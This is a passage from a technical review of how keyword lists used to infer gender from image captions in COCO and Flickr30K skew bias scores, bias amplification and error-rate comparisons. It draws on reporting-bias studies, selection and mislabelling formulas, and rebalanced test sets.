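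More captions don't necessarily solve this. Jacobs and Wallach write a repeated measurement of someone's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error of measurement n. The average approaches h if the errors are unbiased. It doesn't if they lean in one direction, as they do when people exaggerate their height on dating sites, which men do more often and by a larger amount than women. Five captions can likewise correct one writer's slip, but not an assumption that several writers share.

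Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is valid if both have the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach call agreement with other measures of a construct "convergent validity" and warn that comparison with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". Xiang and colleagues treat their labels for Densely Captioned Images as reliable because two captions must agree, but both captions can contain the same guess about the gender of a figure seen from behind.

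### Limits of the human standard

Zhao and colleagues' annotations are themselves one way of measuring perceived gender, and they can't record a gender outside two categories. The "unsure" label doesn't serve that purpose, since workers also used it for people who were too small or hard to see.

The quality controls don't establish which labels are correct either. Workers needed a record of more than 1,000 completed tasks with 98 percent accepted, and they had to label hidden check images correctly. Such checks are good at excluding people who click at random, but they show less about how well the remaining workers judge difficult pictures, because five annotators, including one of the paper's authors, had already agreed on the answers to the check images.

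Because 63.2 percent of the workers were male, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the gender makeup of the workforce affected the labels. They compared the answers of same-gender and mixed-gender pairs of workers. The mean difference in gender labels was 0.109 ± 0.002 for same-gender pairs and 0.112 ± 0.003 for mixed pairs. The team concluded that a different mix of workers would probably have produced similar labels. The test would not detect assumptions that men and women share, for instance about short hair.

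Human annotation and caption-derived labels give nearly the same ratio of men to women. Among the images to which annotators gave one gender, 69.3 percent were male. Meister and colleagues got 69.2 percent from captions, although they used a different part of the dataset. This match doesn't show that a word list keeps a fair sample of the images within each group.

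## Studies of how people word captions of men and women

A word list finds only what caption writers chose to mention. The difference between what a picture contains and what people say about it is called reporting bias. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, treat a mention as the outcome of two separate questions: is the thing visible, and is it worth saying? Let z = 1 if something is visible in image I, and y = 1 if the captions mention it. The chance of a mention is then

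P(y = 1 | I) = P(y = 1 | z = 1, I) · P(z = 1 | I) + P(y = 1 | z = 0, I) · P(z = 0 | I).

For gender, the first term covers writers who state a gender the picture shows, and the second covers writers who guess. Every probability depends on the image, so how often writers omit gender and how often they guess it can vary with the kind of picture.

Misra and colleagues did not study gender, but they measured how often captions omit 73 kinds of object that occur in both COCO's captions and its object labels. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Writers also leave out typical features. In one of the paper's examples, people describe a scooter as yellow but don't mention that bananas are.

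The studies of COCO captions and object names below have no separate gender labels, so they infer a pictured person's gender from some of the annotators' words and then examine what the other words left out.

### Neutral words in captions of men and women

Bhargava made the most direct count for COCO, using the 2017 training images in which every caption describes one person. The test compares images where all five writers used a word for the same gender with images where four did and the fifth used a neutral word.

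| | Five gendered captions | Four gendered, one neutral | Share with a neutral caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male images | 5,058 | 3,199 | 39% |
| Female images | 3,012 | 1,345 | 31% |

A chi-squared test, which measures how far such counts are from those expected if the rates were equal, gives 76.36 with one degree of freedom. Chance alone would almost never produce a value this large.

A word list still selects all 12,614 of these images at any threshold up to four, because each has four gendered captions. They may indicate what happens where fewer writers mention gender. The same test doesn't work for images that a list misses completely, because all five captions are neutral and there is no gender to sort them by.

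The counts show that writers mention gender far less often in some images than the average suggests, so a uniform rate of omission can't explain the missed images. If writers mentioned gender independently, at one fixed rate p for men and another for women, the second column divided by the first would equal 5(1 − p)/p. The counts then give p as about 0.89 for men and 0.92 for women. At those rates, only about eight images in the whole set would have four or more neutral captions, but Bhargava found 2,819 such images in a slightly smaller set of training images.

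Bhargava attributes the difference to writers stating gender more readily when they see a woman. The pictures may also explain part of it. Meister and colleagues found that men take up less of the frame than women in COCO, and a smaller figure shows less of the detail a writer would use to judge gender. Captions alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

For groups, the corresponding shares were 348 of 717 male images (49 percent) and 140 of 332 female images (42 percent). This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but that is weak evidence that writers treat groups of men and women alike. The gap of six percentage points is not much smaller than the eight points for individuals, and the test had less than a tenth as many images.

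### Names for people playing sports

Five captions per image is a small sample for measuring how people refer to one person. In ManyNames, a dataset of 25,000 images, an average of 31 people named one marked object in each image. The images come from Visual Genome, which overlaps with COCO. *Run Like a Girl!* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) used ManyNames to test whether people are less likely to name a woman by the sport she is playing.

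The researchers kept images that people had given at least one sports name, such as "surfer" or "tennis player", and at least one of the words "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". They discarded images for which people had named both genders, leaving 1,219 images of males and 527 of females. Sports names made up 46 percent of the names for males and 35 percent for females. For one picture of a woman surfing, 16 people wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer". For a man surfing, 24 wrote "surfer", six "man", two "boy" and two "person". A model trained on ManyNames showed a similar gap on 89 test images, with 48.5 percent for males and 36.6 percent for females.

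Harrison and colleagues conclude that people think of female athletes less as athletes, but their statistical model compares the genders without accounting for the sport. Five of the 16 sports names, including "batter" and "pitcher", are used mainly in baseball. If baseball pictures show mostly men, the available nouns could explain some of the gap between men and women. The selection rule may also hide part of the effect, because it excludes pictures without a gendered name, such as one that everyone named "surfer".

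The finding suggests that a list of gendered words would miss a larger share of pictures of sportsmen than of sportswomen. As a rough illustration, suppose five people caption each image and independently use only a sports noun at the ManyNames rates, 46 percent for men and 35 percent for women. All five would do so for 2.1 percent of the male images (0.46⁵) and 0.5 percent of the female ones (0.35⁵). If an image needed at least two gendered captions to be selected, the list would miss 14 percent of the male images and 5 percent of the female ones.

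Harrison and colleagues think it plausible that the bias in object names extends to captions, but they did not test this inference. Someone who must give a single name has to choose between "man" and "surfer", whereas a caption writer can write "a man surfing" or add "his board".

### Expected roles and plain portraits

The tendency to leave out gender more often for men doesn't hold in every setting. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) cites earlier research showing that speakers mention a person's sex more often when the role is untraditional for that sex, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". If caption writers do the same, a keyword list will tend to miss men on surfboards and women in nursing uniforms. Whether the list misses more men or more women would then depend on the scene, and overall counts for men and women would partly hide this. Neither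 the COCO nor the ManyNames counts test this for occupations.

Flickr30K contains over 30,000 photographs with five captions each. Van Miltenburg used it to study mentions of ethnicity, checking by hand the 697 pictures with "baby" in a caption. Captions mentioned ethnicity in three of the 66 pictures of Asian babies, four of the 36 of black babies and only five of the 504 of white babies. The numbers of marked babies are small, but the contrast is large. Finding it required looking at the pictures, because a keyword search for "white" and "fair-skinned" would have found the five marked pictures of white babies but not the other 499.

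When the scene is the same for everyone, people can mention gender as often for men as for women. For *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) showed workers 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. The workers described each portrait in ten words or short phrases. American workers included a gender word in 75 percent of their responses for both white men and white women. For workers in India, the figures were 74 percent for white men and 70 percent for white women.

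The gap in COCO is therefore more likely to depend on what men and women are doing in the pictures, or how large they appear, than on a general habit of naming women's gender. But in the portraits, workers mentioned gender less often for Asian women, doing so in 60 percent of responses from India and 64 percent from the United States. They commented more often on ethnicity and the shape of facial features. If captions follow the same pattern, a gender list will miss Asian women more often than white women, and a comparison of all men with all women will not show this difference.

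About a quarter of the American responses for white people did not mention gender, even though respondents could see the face clearly and had ten chances to mention it. The omission rate is probably lower for full captions, because a tag such as "brown hair" needs no noun for the person.

### Words a list can and cannot hold

How much a longer list could recover depends on the words people use instead of "man" and "woman". Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018), in *Talking about other people*, found 19,634 distinct labels for people in Flickr30K. Only 5,526 of them, or 28 percent, end in "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "male", "female" or a plural of these. Each label, such as "a man", counts once however many captions contain it, so these figures show how much variety in wording a list has to handle but give little indication of how many images it will miss.

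A later study sorts the nouns themselves. van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people?*, took 170 nouns for people from captions written by nine systems trained on COCO and grouped them by meaning. Most of the groups contain words that state a gender and words that don't:

| Kind of noun | Words a gendered list can hold | Words that leave gender open |
|---|---|---|
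| Age | "boy", "girl", "lady" | "baby", "toddler", "kid", "adult" |
| Relationship | "father", "daughter", "bride" | "friend", "patient", "couple", "customer" |
| Occupation or status | "king", "camera man" | "police officer", "farmer", "coach", "clown" |
| Activity | None among the published examples | "skier", "swimmer", "pedestrian", "commuter" |
| Group | "men", "ladies" | "crowd", "passengers", "construction workers" |

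A longer list helps with the words in the middle column. It could include "cowboy", which is in none of the seven lists compared earlier. A program matching whole words finds "man" in "camera man" but would miss "cameraman" unless someone had added it to the list. Adding words like these does not catch the words in the right column, which are the only ones in the row for activities.

Descriptions around the noun can help, but less reliably. Van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted them into 20 categories, including clothing, hair, mood, fitness and religion. Many suggest a gender without stating it, such as "bearded", "kilted" and "sari-garbed", which all occur in Flickr30K. Xiang and colleagues count "pregnant" as feminine, but none of the seven lists includes "bearded" as masculine. Someone who adds such words to a list is inferring gender from appearance rather than recording a gender that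 the writer stated.

Captions can also describe the same activity with a noun or a verb. Van Miltenburg and colleagues contrast "a man playing basketball" with "male basketball player". All seven lists match the first phrase. The only gendered word in the second is "male", which three of the lists lack, including the two that search only for "man" and "woman".

### When writers contradict each other

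Writers who state a gender for the same image sometimes disagree. Bhargava's counts of images in which one writer contradicted the other four can be combined with the counts of unanimous and partly neutral captions to calculate the rate at which the conflict rule removes images from each group.

| Gender used by at least four writers | Images | Removed because the fifth writer disagreed | Share removed |
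|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 4,434 | 77 | 1.7% |
| Male | 8,304 | 47 | 0.6% |

If four matching captions indicate the right gender, the rule removes images of women at about three times the rate of images of men. At the men's rate, it would have removed about 25 images of women instead of 77. Bhargava suggests that caption writers mistake women for men more often than the reverse because they expect men, who are more common in the pictures.

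The conflict rule lowers women's share of these images only slightly, from 34.8 percent to 34.5 percent. Which women it removes matters more. Bhargava prints two pictures in which the person is plainly a woman but two of the five writers called her a man. In one she carries a surfboard, and in the other she has windsurfing gear. Two hand-picked examples don't establish a pattern, but if writers mistake women for men mainly in settings they associate with men, the rule removes some of the pictures that would be most useful in a test for stereotypes.

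### Agreement without visible evidence

The reverse problem is harder to detect because the captions look consistent. In one of Bhargava's examples, a distant figure in black surfs a river. Three writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person", although nothing in the picture rules out a woman. In another, a blurred rider balances a motorcycle on its back wheel. Three writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person". The third shows someone curled up asleep under a blanket. Two writers called the sleeper a "woman", one a "girl" and two a "child".

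A list that includes "girl" labels the surfer and the rider male and the sleeper female at any threshold up to three captions, while the two-word list has only two matches for the sleeper. The conflict rule excludes none of the three. Bhargava had the impression that caption writers assumed a man much more often than a woman, but could not count the cases because people would have to go through the pictures and decide in which ones gender is visible.

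Agreement is a poor test here because the writers' guesses depend on the scene. If three writers each guess the gender of a figure they can't make out, and each is equally likely to guess either gender, all three agree a quarter of the time. If the motorcycle leads each of them to guess "man" nine times out of ten, they agree 73 percent of the time. The conflict rule therefore catches most guesses when the scene suggests neither gender but misses most when it strongly suggests one, so the unsupported labels that remain are concentrated in stereotyped scenes.

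### Guesses about families and jobs

Caption writers guess at more than gender. Workers on Flickr30K were told not to make unfounded assumptions about what was happening, but many did. Van Miltenburg sorted these assumptions into six kinds of "unwarranted inference": activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. For example, writers called older people with children parents and described a man in a workshop as a graphic designer. In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) attributes such guesses to the task, in which people describe a picture without its context and so fill in the missing details.

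Caption writers' guesses about relationships and jobs affect which words a list can find. One Flickr30K photograph shows a young woman and a bald man facing each other. The first writer described "a blond girl and a bald man". Two others wrote that "her boss" was telling her off, one calling her a "girl" and the other a "worker". The remaining two used no gendered words, mentioning a manager, an employee and "Sonic employees".

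The two-word list matches "man" but not "girl", so it labels the picture male. A longer list that includes "girl" matches both genders and correctly drops the picture, but only because the first writer used the word "man". The other writers called him a "boss" or a "manager", so without the first caption the longer list would match only feminine words and label the picture female.

If a caption writer guesses that a woman holding a baby is its "mother", a list containing that word correctly labels her female even if the guess is wrong. None of the seven lists includes "grandmother", so the program misses the gender when a writer uses that word.

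### Captions in other languages

The same habits appear outside English. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) compared Dutch, German and English captions for 1,014 Flickr30K images, with five captions per image in each language. Writers in all three languages made unwarranted inferences, especially that a woman with an infant was its mother. For one picture, some writers in each language assumed an older woman was the grandmother. The study gives examples but no rates, so it can't show whether these guesses are equally common in the three languages.

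The study does show why translating an English list would not be enough. The German captions contain 5,709 different words, 31 percent more than the 4,355 in the English ones, which the study attributes to German compound words. Dutch, which also forms compounds, has 5,193. A list therefore needs more word forms in both languages than in English. It also needs regional words. One German caption begins "Zwei Buben" ("two boys"), which a list containing only the standard word "Junge" and its plurals would miss.

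In languages with grammatical gender, articles and noun endings are an unreliable substitute for a word list, because many nouns keep the same grammatical gender whatever the gender of the person they describe. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of image generators, lists examples such as French "une sentinelle" and German "die Wache", both feminine nouns for a guard of either gender. "Der Backfisch", an old German word for a teenage girl, is masculine.

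There seems to be no published test of a caption word list in a highly gendered language. The closest evidence is from *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), which tested three multilingual versions of the CLIP model in ten languages and measured larger biases in the highly gendered ones. It used balanced sets of face images whose labels don't depend on captions, so its results don't show how many pictures a French or German word list would miss.

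### Misses and false matches in real captions

A list can also match a word that doesn't describe a person in the picture. Of the 697 Flickr30K pictures with "baby" in a caption, 73 (about one in ten) contained no baby. Some of the captions mentioned a "white baby stroller". None of these studies measured the rate for "man" or "woman", which may be quite different.

Paintings cause a related error. COCO's captions for a mural describe a "boy", and a program using a list that includes the word counts the painted figure the same way as a photographed child. The table gives the result for each caption before the program combines all five.

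| Problem | Real caption or phrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss: noun for an activity | "a snowboarder riding the slopes amongst a skier" (COCO) | None of the seven lists finds a gender |
| Miss: general neutral noun | "a person surfing in a large deep river" (COCO) | None finds a gender |
| Miss: informal word | "A guy on a snowboard skiing down a mountain slop" (COCO) | Only Xiang and colleagues' list finds a gender |
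| Miss: gendered noun absent from shorter lists | "this lady is walking along the shore on a beach" (COCO) | The two-word lists and Tang and colleagues' list find nothing |
| Miss: gender only in a pronoun | "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture" (Flickr30K) | Only the two lists with pronouns find a gender |
| Miss: relative absent from the lists | "grandmother" (Flickr30K; no full caption found) | None finds a gender |
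| Miss: misspelled gendered word | No real caption found; Smith and colleagues name the problem | The program doesn't recognise the word |
| Wrong gender: woman called a man | "A man carries a surf board as a dog walks beside him" (COCO) | Masculine match; conflicts with the captions that say "woman" or "lady" |
| Unsupported match: gender not visible | "A man is riding a motorcycle on one wheel" (COCO) | Every list finds a masculine word |
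| False match: painted figure | "Painting of a boy in baseball cap writing on a bus window" (COCO) | The five longer lists find a masculine word |
| False neutral match: type of video game | "A man playing a first person shooter video game" (COCO) | "Person" matches but refers to the game |
| False neutral match: object for a baby | "white baby stroller" (Flickr30K) | "Baby" matches Tang and colleagues' neutral list but refers to the stroller |

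## How uneven selection shifts a bias score

If caption writers state gender more often for women than for men, a word list keeps a larger share of the pictures of women, and every count based on the labelled images overrepresents women. The size of this skew depends on the ratio between the share of women's pictures kept and the share of men's. Missing 90 percent of both groups leaves the balance between them unchanged, but missing a fifth of the men and none of the women shifts it noticeably.

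### The bias score and bias amplification

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced the score that Tang and colleagues later used to balance their test set. For each type of object, it is the male share of the labelled images that contain the object:

b(object, man) = c(object, man) / [c(object, man) + c(object, woman)],

where c is the number of images with that object and that gender label. A score of 0.5 means that the object appears equally often with men and women. In COCO, the 2017 study found an average of 0.65, with 86.6 percent of object types above 0.5 and 37.9 percent at 0.7 or higher.

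An object can score above 0.5, and so count as leaning male, simply because most of the images show men. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the 2017 data and found a score of 0.56 for ovens. But about 71 percent of all the labelled images show men, so ovens appear in a smaller share of the pictures of men than of the pictures of women.

Bias amplification is the change in the score from the training data to a model's predictions on new images. Keyboards scored 0.70 in the training data and 0.83 in the predictions, an amplification of 0.13. If an object's training images show mostly women, the calculation uses the score for women instead. In the 2017 study, the average amplification on the development images was 0.036 over all objects and 0.081 for objects with a training score above 0.7.

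### Selection multiplies the odds

Suppose a collection has M pictures of men with surfboards and W pictures of women with surfboards. A labelling rule keeps a share s_m of the first group and a share s_w of the second. The researcher then counts s_m × M men and s_w × W women, so

observed odds = (M / W) × (s_m / s_w).

The odds are the number of men per woman, and the score equals odds / (1 + odds). A true score of 0.65 corresponds to odds of 1.86. If the rule keeps 80 percent of the men and all of the women, the odds fall to 1.49 and the score to 0.60. Collecting more images with the same rule makes the estimate more precise, but it stays centered near 0.60.

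The same ratio moves some scores more than others. A ratio of 0.8 lowers a true score of 0.95 to about 0.94, but it lowers a true score of 0.50 to about 0.44. Objects with true scores near 0.50 are therefore the most likely to cross that midpoint.

### The effect of the caption threshold

In the study of sports names, 54 percent of the names for males and 65 percent of the names for females were not sports nouns. To illustrate, we can treat these as the chances that any one caption states the person's gender, and assume that the five writers choose independently. The table shows how each caption threshold would then change the score of an object whose true score is 0.65.

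| Captions that must state gender | Men kept | Women kept | s_m / s_w | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97.9% | 99.5% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| At least 2 | 85.9% | 94.6% | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| At least 3 | 57.5% | 76.5% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| At least 4 | 24.1% | 42.8% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| All 5 | 4.6% | 11.6% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distortion is too small to matter at a threshold of one, but at a threshold of five, an object that appears with nearly two men for every woman seems to lean female. Raising the threshold improves accuracy, as Dora Zhao and colleagues found, but it also pushes the ratio s_m / s_w further from 1.

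The male share also falls in Bhargava's counts of real captions as the selection rule gets stricter. Among training images of one person with no conflicting captions, 8,257 have at least four masculine captions and 4,357 have at least four feminine ones, so men make up 65.5 percent. If all five captions must state the gender, the counts fall to 5,058 and 3,012, and the male share to 62.7 percent. Moving from four captions to five multiplies the odds that a selected image shows a man by 0.89, compared with 0.70 in the table. The effect is probably smaller in the real captions because most of these images don't show sport, and writers mention gender more often in other pictures.

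COCO has thousands of images with four or five neutral captions, so real captions of the same image are not independent. In the extreme case where all five writers make the same choice, every threshold keeps 54 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.83, and the observed score is 0.61.

Dependence between captions therefore moves the ratio further from 1 than in the table for lenient rules, with thresholds of one or two, and closer to 1 for stricter rules. Real captions fall between independence and complete agreement, so the common any-caption rule is less safe than it appears from its 98 and 99.5 percent. This also assumes that captions of men and captions of women are equally dependent, which nobody seems to have checked.

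The ratio can also differ between objects. If it were the same for all of them, the scores would shift but the objects would stay in the same order from most male to most female. If writers state gender mainly when it is unexpected, for example, skateboards will look less male than they are and ovens less female, and the dataset will appear less stereotyped than it is.

### When the distortion cancels

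Bias amplification compares two scores, so an error that affects both in the same way might disappear. It does if the researcher compares them as log odds:

log(observed odds) = log(true odds) + log(s_m / s_w).

If the training images and the predictions have the same ratio s_m / s_w, the last term cancels when the researcher subtracts one bias score from the other.

The term doesn't drop out of the 2017 measure, because that measure subtracts the scores themselves. If the true scores for keyboards are 0.70 and 0.83, and the ratio of 0.40 from the strictest threshold applies to both, the observed scores are 0.48 and 0.66. The difference grows from 0.13 to 0.18. Because the training score is now below 0.5, the formula also switches to the score for women and gives −0.18, so an amplified association with men appears as a weakened association with women. The change in log odds is 0.74 with or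 without the selection. The two methods differ little when the ratio is near 1. At a ratio of 0.91, the difference between the observed scores is 0.14.

In the original study, the distortion should roughly cancel because Jieyu Zhao and colleagues assumed that the training and evaluation images came from the same distribution, and their classifier predicted a gender for every image. It had no gender-neutral option such as "surfer".

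A captioning model does have that option. If a researcher calculates the training score from human captions and the prediction score from captions the model writes, each has its own ratio, and

measured change in log odds = true change + log(model ratio / human ratio).

Even a model that mentions gender as often as people do can appear to change the bias, because it usually writes one caption per image where COCO has five. Suppose the model's captions state gender for 54 percent of men and 65 percent of women, and are never wrong. The ratio of men's rate to women's is then 0.83, compared with 0.98 for the human captions under the any-caption rule. An object with a true score of 0.70 would score 0.70 in the human captions and 0.66 in the model's. This apparent reduction of nearly 0.04 is as large as the average amplification found in 2017.

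A reanalysis of the 2017 classifier shows how sensitive the measure is to a shift that affects all objects. The classifier predicted "man" for 75.6 percent of the test images, while only 71.2 percent had that label. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its decision threshold so that the percentages matched, the average amplification on the test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Before the adjustment, the odds of a "man" prediction were 1.25 times the odds of a "man" label, enough to raise an object's score from 0.65 to 0.70. If the selection ratios for human and model captions differed by the same factor, they would produce a false result of similar size.

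Their replacement measure separates two effects that the original score combines, which are how a person's gender affects the objects the model detects and how the objects affect the gender it predicts. The classifier detected keyboards in 0.20 percent of the pictures of men, although 0.32 percent contained one. It predicted "man" for 78 percent of the keyboard pictures, although only 70 percent showed men. The amplification therefore came from the gender predictions.

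The first of these effects is also less sensitive to uneven selection, because it uses the share of men's pictures that contain a keyboard. Losing half of the men's pictures at random leaves that share unchanged. The share does change if a rule loses more men with surfboards than men with keyboards, as the evidence on sports nouns suggests it would.

### Wrong labels

Selection is about which images get a label. Images with the wrong label have a separate effect, which is easiest to see in question answering, where the labels only divide the test into two groups. Let e_m and e_w be a model's true error rates for pictures of men and women. If a share α of the images labelled male really show women, and a share β of those labelled female really show men, the measured rates are

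male group: (1 − α)e_m + αe_w

female group: βe_m + (1 − β)e_w.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × (e_m − e_w).

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved this for a broad class of fairness measures in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. The same factor pulls a measured AUC towards chance. When Tang and colleagues checked their labels, they found that 5 percent of the male labels and 8 percent of the female labels were wrong. If every one of those images had shown the other gender, a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.7. Most of those images were too vague to label, so the actual loss from swapped labels is probably smaller.

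Wrong labels affect a captioning test differently, because the researcher also uses the label to judge the model's answer. When the label is wrong, a correct caption counts as an error. A model that named every person's gender correctly would appear to fail on 5 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women, so the wrong labels would create a false gap of three percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the mislabelled images are a random sample of the group they really belong to. Caption writers' guesses break this assumption. Imagine 1,000 pictures of men, 100 of them with snowboards, and 1,000 pictures of women, 60 of them with snowboards. The true gap is 4 percentage points. If caption writers label 20 of the women with snowboards "man", the male group has 120 snowboard pictures out of 1,020 and the female group has 40 out of 980. The gap almost doubles, to 7.7 points. Mislabelling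 20 women at random would have narrowed the gap slightly, from 4 points to 3.9.

This matters for methods that assume errors are random. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) uses the same formula to choose between imperfect sets of group labels. Random errors make two groups look more alike, so the method chooses the set that shows the largest difference between them. Applied to captions, it could choose the set with the most stereotyped guesses.

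### Errors on the images left out

When researchers test a model only on images whose captions state a gender, they learn its error rate on those images. If k is the share of images kept, the error rate on the whole collection is

k × (error on kept images) + (1 − k) × (error on dropped images).

The test doesn't measure the model's error rate on the images the word list drops. In Dora Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the two-word rule correctly labelled a third of the images to which annotators could assign one gender. If a model gets the gender wrong on 2 percent of that third, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.7 percent, if it makes no errors on the rest, to 67 percent, if it gets all the rest wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but only labels for the dropped images can narrow the range.

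Xiang and colleagues tested six recent models on COCO images that had passed both a caption filter and a check against human-annotated labels. When the models had no example captions to imitate, their error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Images that pass both checks are probably easier than those left out. The small gaps are good evidence about clear images of one person, but only weak evidence about harder cases such as distant surfers.

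The same models had much larger gaps on pictures of people at work, where they had to choose between "his" and "her". For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the error rate was 27.5 points higher for women, compared with 0.1 points on the COCO captions. The tasks differ too much to attribute the larger gaps to selection, but a near-zero gap on one set of images may not hold on another.

A second kind of selection is to count only the captions in which the model states a gender. Xiang and colleagues did this to check a method for reducing bias that replaces the photographs in the examples shown to a model with computer-generated ones. The method made the gaps smaller, but the models also mentioned gender less often, which could alone have explained the change. When the team recalculated the gaps using only captions that stated a gender, most were still smaller. For Phi-3.5-vision with eight examples of women,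 the gap fell from 2.5 points to 1.6.

This check is incomplete because the two calculations can cover different pictures. Suppose a model gets the gender wrong in 20 unclear pictures out of 1,000 pictures of women. If it then writes "person" for ten of those 20, its error rate among captions that state a gender falls from 2.0 to 1.0 percent, although it is no better at recognising gender. Comparing only pictures for which the model states a gender both times would avoid this problem.

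### Whether different words give a different score

The choice of words can change a result, and the strongest evidence comes from research on text. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists of "seed" words from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Researchers use these lists to represent a concept such as "female" in word embeddings, which turn each word into numbers based on the words around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

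Researchers tested whether book reviews associate women with unpleasantness more strongly in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female terms were to a set of unpleasant words. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", and another included "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". The genres hardly differed with some lists but differed a lot with others, so the choice of list could decide the conclusion.

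In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rebuilt the experiments without the original code and again found that different female lists gave very different results. They also reproduced most of the other findings. One exception was the finding that pairs of similar lists capture a difference less well, which held for news and Wikipedia text but not for the book reviews.

Only part of this applies to captions. In an embedding, each seed word contributes its own associations, so replacing "woman" with "nanny" changes what the researcher is measuring. A caption list uses words only to sort pictures, so "woman" and "lady" produce the same label whatever their associations. Rare words also matter less in a caption list because they match few captions, whereas an embedding measure that averages its seeds gives rare and common words equal weight.

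Different keywords can select different images. Adding "boy" and "girl" to a word list brings in pictures of children, along with their toys and school uniforms. Adding "mother" may bring in more kitchens than adding "father" does. Either change can alter an object's bias score even if every new label is correct.

COCO's average score seems stable. Tang and colleagues used seven pairs of words instead of one and, like the 2017 study, got an average of 0.65, with 90 percent of objects leaning male. But the two studies filtered their images differently and covered different numbers of object types, and individual objects' scores can change in opposite directions without changing the average. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing several lists before relying on one, which for captions would mean recalculating each object's score with each list.

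## Experiments that change the test images

Few researchers have tested whether a bias score changes with a second word list. More often, they keep the labels and change the images by choosing a different subset, hiding part of each image or editing the person in it. These changes can alter a score substantially, but much of the difference comes from what the images show and would remain even if every label were correct.

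### Equal numbers of men and women

Burns and colleagues tested one captioning model on two sets of COCO images whose gender labels came from word lists. The first set had roughly one woman for every three men, and the model stated the wrong gender for 12.83 percent of the images. For the second, they drew 500 images of each gender at random from the first, and the error rate rose to 19.30 percent.

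The model had not become worse at recognising anyone. On the first set, it already got the gender wrong for 34.11 percent of the women and 4.23 percent of the men. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two,

overall error = w × (error for women) + (1 − w) × (error for men),

where w is the share of images showing women. At w = 0.29 this gives 12.9 percent, and at w = 0.5 it gives 19.2 percent. Practically the whole rise comes from giving women more weight. A model with similar error rates for both genders barely reacts to the change. Burns and colleagues' own model, trained to avoid guessing when the person is covered, went from 7.02 to 8.10 percent.

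Men and women appear with different things even when a test set has equal numbers of each, so the two groups still aren't comparable. The first model got the gender wrong in 30.3 percent of the images with umbrellas and 27.7 percent of those with kitchens, but in 2.8 percent of those with skateboards and 1.7 percent of those with ties. Most people with skateboards or ties in COCO are men, so a model that always wrote "man" for them would rarely be wrong.

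### Equal numbers with each object

Tang and colleagues built a test set of 500 images per gender in which each type of object appeared about equally often with men and with women. The average gender error of the captioning models they tested rose from 7.7 percent on the original test images to 12.1 percent on the new set, where it was 16.7 percent for women and 7.7 percent for men.

Part of this rise again comes from weighting. With one woman for every three men, error rates of 16.7 percent for women and 7.7 percent for men would average about 10 percent. Having equal numbers of women and men therefore explains roughly half of the increase from 7.7 to 12.1 percent. The other half suggests that the chosen images were harder, as expected if the models had been relying on objects. This is a rough estimate, because Tang and colleagues give separate rates for men and women only for the new set.

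The results for one of the 11 models support the estimate. It made more errors on men (15.5 percent) than on women (11.3 percent), so a larger share of women should have lowered its overall error. Instead, the error rose from 12.1 to 13.4 percent. With 1,000 test images, a rise of that size in a single model could also be due to chance.

The balanced set changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. AdapAtt, which selects for each word whether to use the image and which part of it, had the second-lowest error on the original images, at 5.5 percent. On the balanced set it had the second-highest, at 15.3 percent, and it got the gender wrong for 26.8 percent of the women. Choosing a captioning model by its score on the original images would have favored one of the worst for women.

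Tang and colleagues also re-split COCO's training and test images so that the test set contains combinations that are rare in training. Models retrained on this split made even more errors, with an average increase of 3.25 percentage points for women. Because the training images changed too, the increase can't be attributed to the test images alone.

These are all older captioning models, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Xiang and colleagues found gaps below two percentage points in recent models on clear pictures of one person. For current models too, any overall error rate depends on how many women are in the test images and what surrounds them.

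Balancing how often objects appear with each gender still leaves other differences. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) demonstrates this with small sets of COCO captions. One set has 50 captions with a masculine pronoun and the word "bed", and 50 with a feminine pronoun and "bed". Among the feminine captions, 20 use a form of "lie" and 30 use a form of "sit". Among the masculine captions, 30 use "lie" and 20 use "sit". In the most uneven version, the split is 45 to 5. A score that counts how often beds appear with each gender is 0.5 in every version, even though the captions for men and women differ in how often they use "lie" and "sit".

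Rebalancing also cannot restore images that the word list left out. Burns and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both chose from images that already had a label derived from their captions. An image of a person called only "surfer" in all five captions could not enter either set.

### Retrieval scores and a program that counts words

Bias@K is a retrieval score, the average of (men − women) / (men + women) over all queries, counting only the K top-ranked images for each query. A query that returns no labelled image scores zero.

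Smith and colleagues compare it with a second score, MaxSkew@K. For each gender, they divide its share of the returned images by its share of the whole collection and take the natural logarithm. They keep the larger of the two results:

MaxSkew@K = max over genders of ln(share among the K images / share in the collection).

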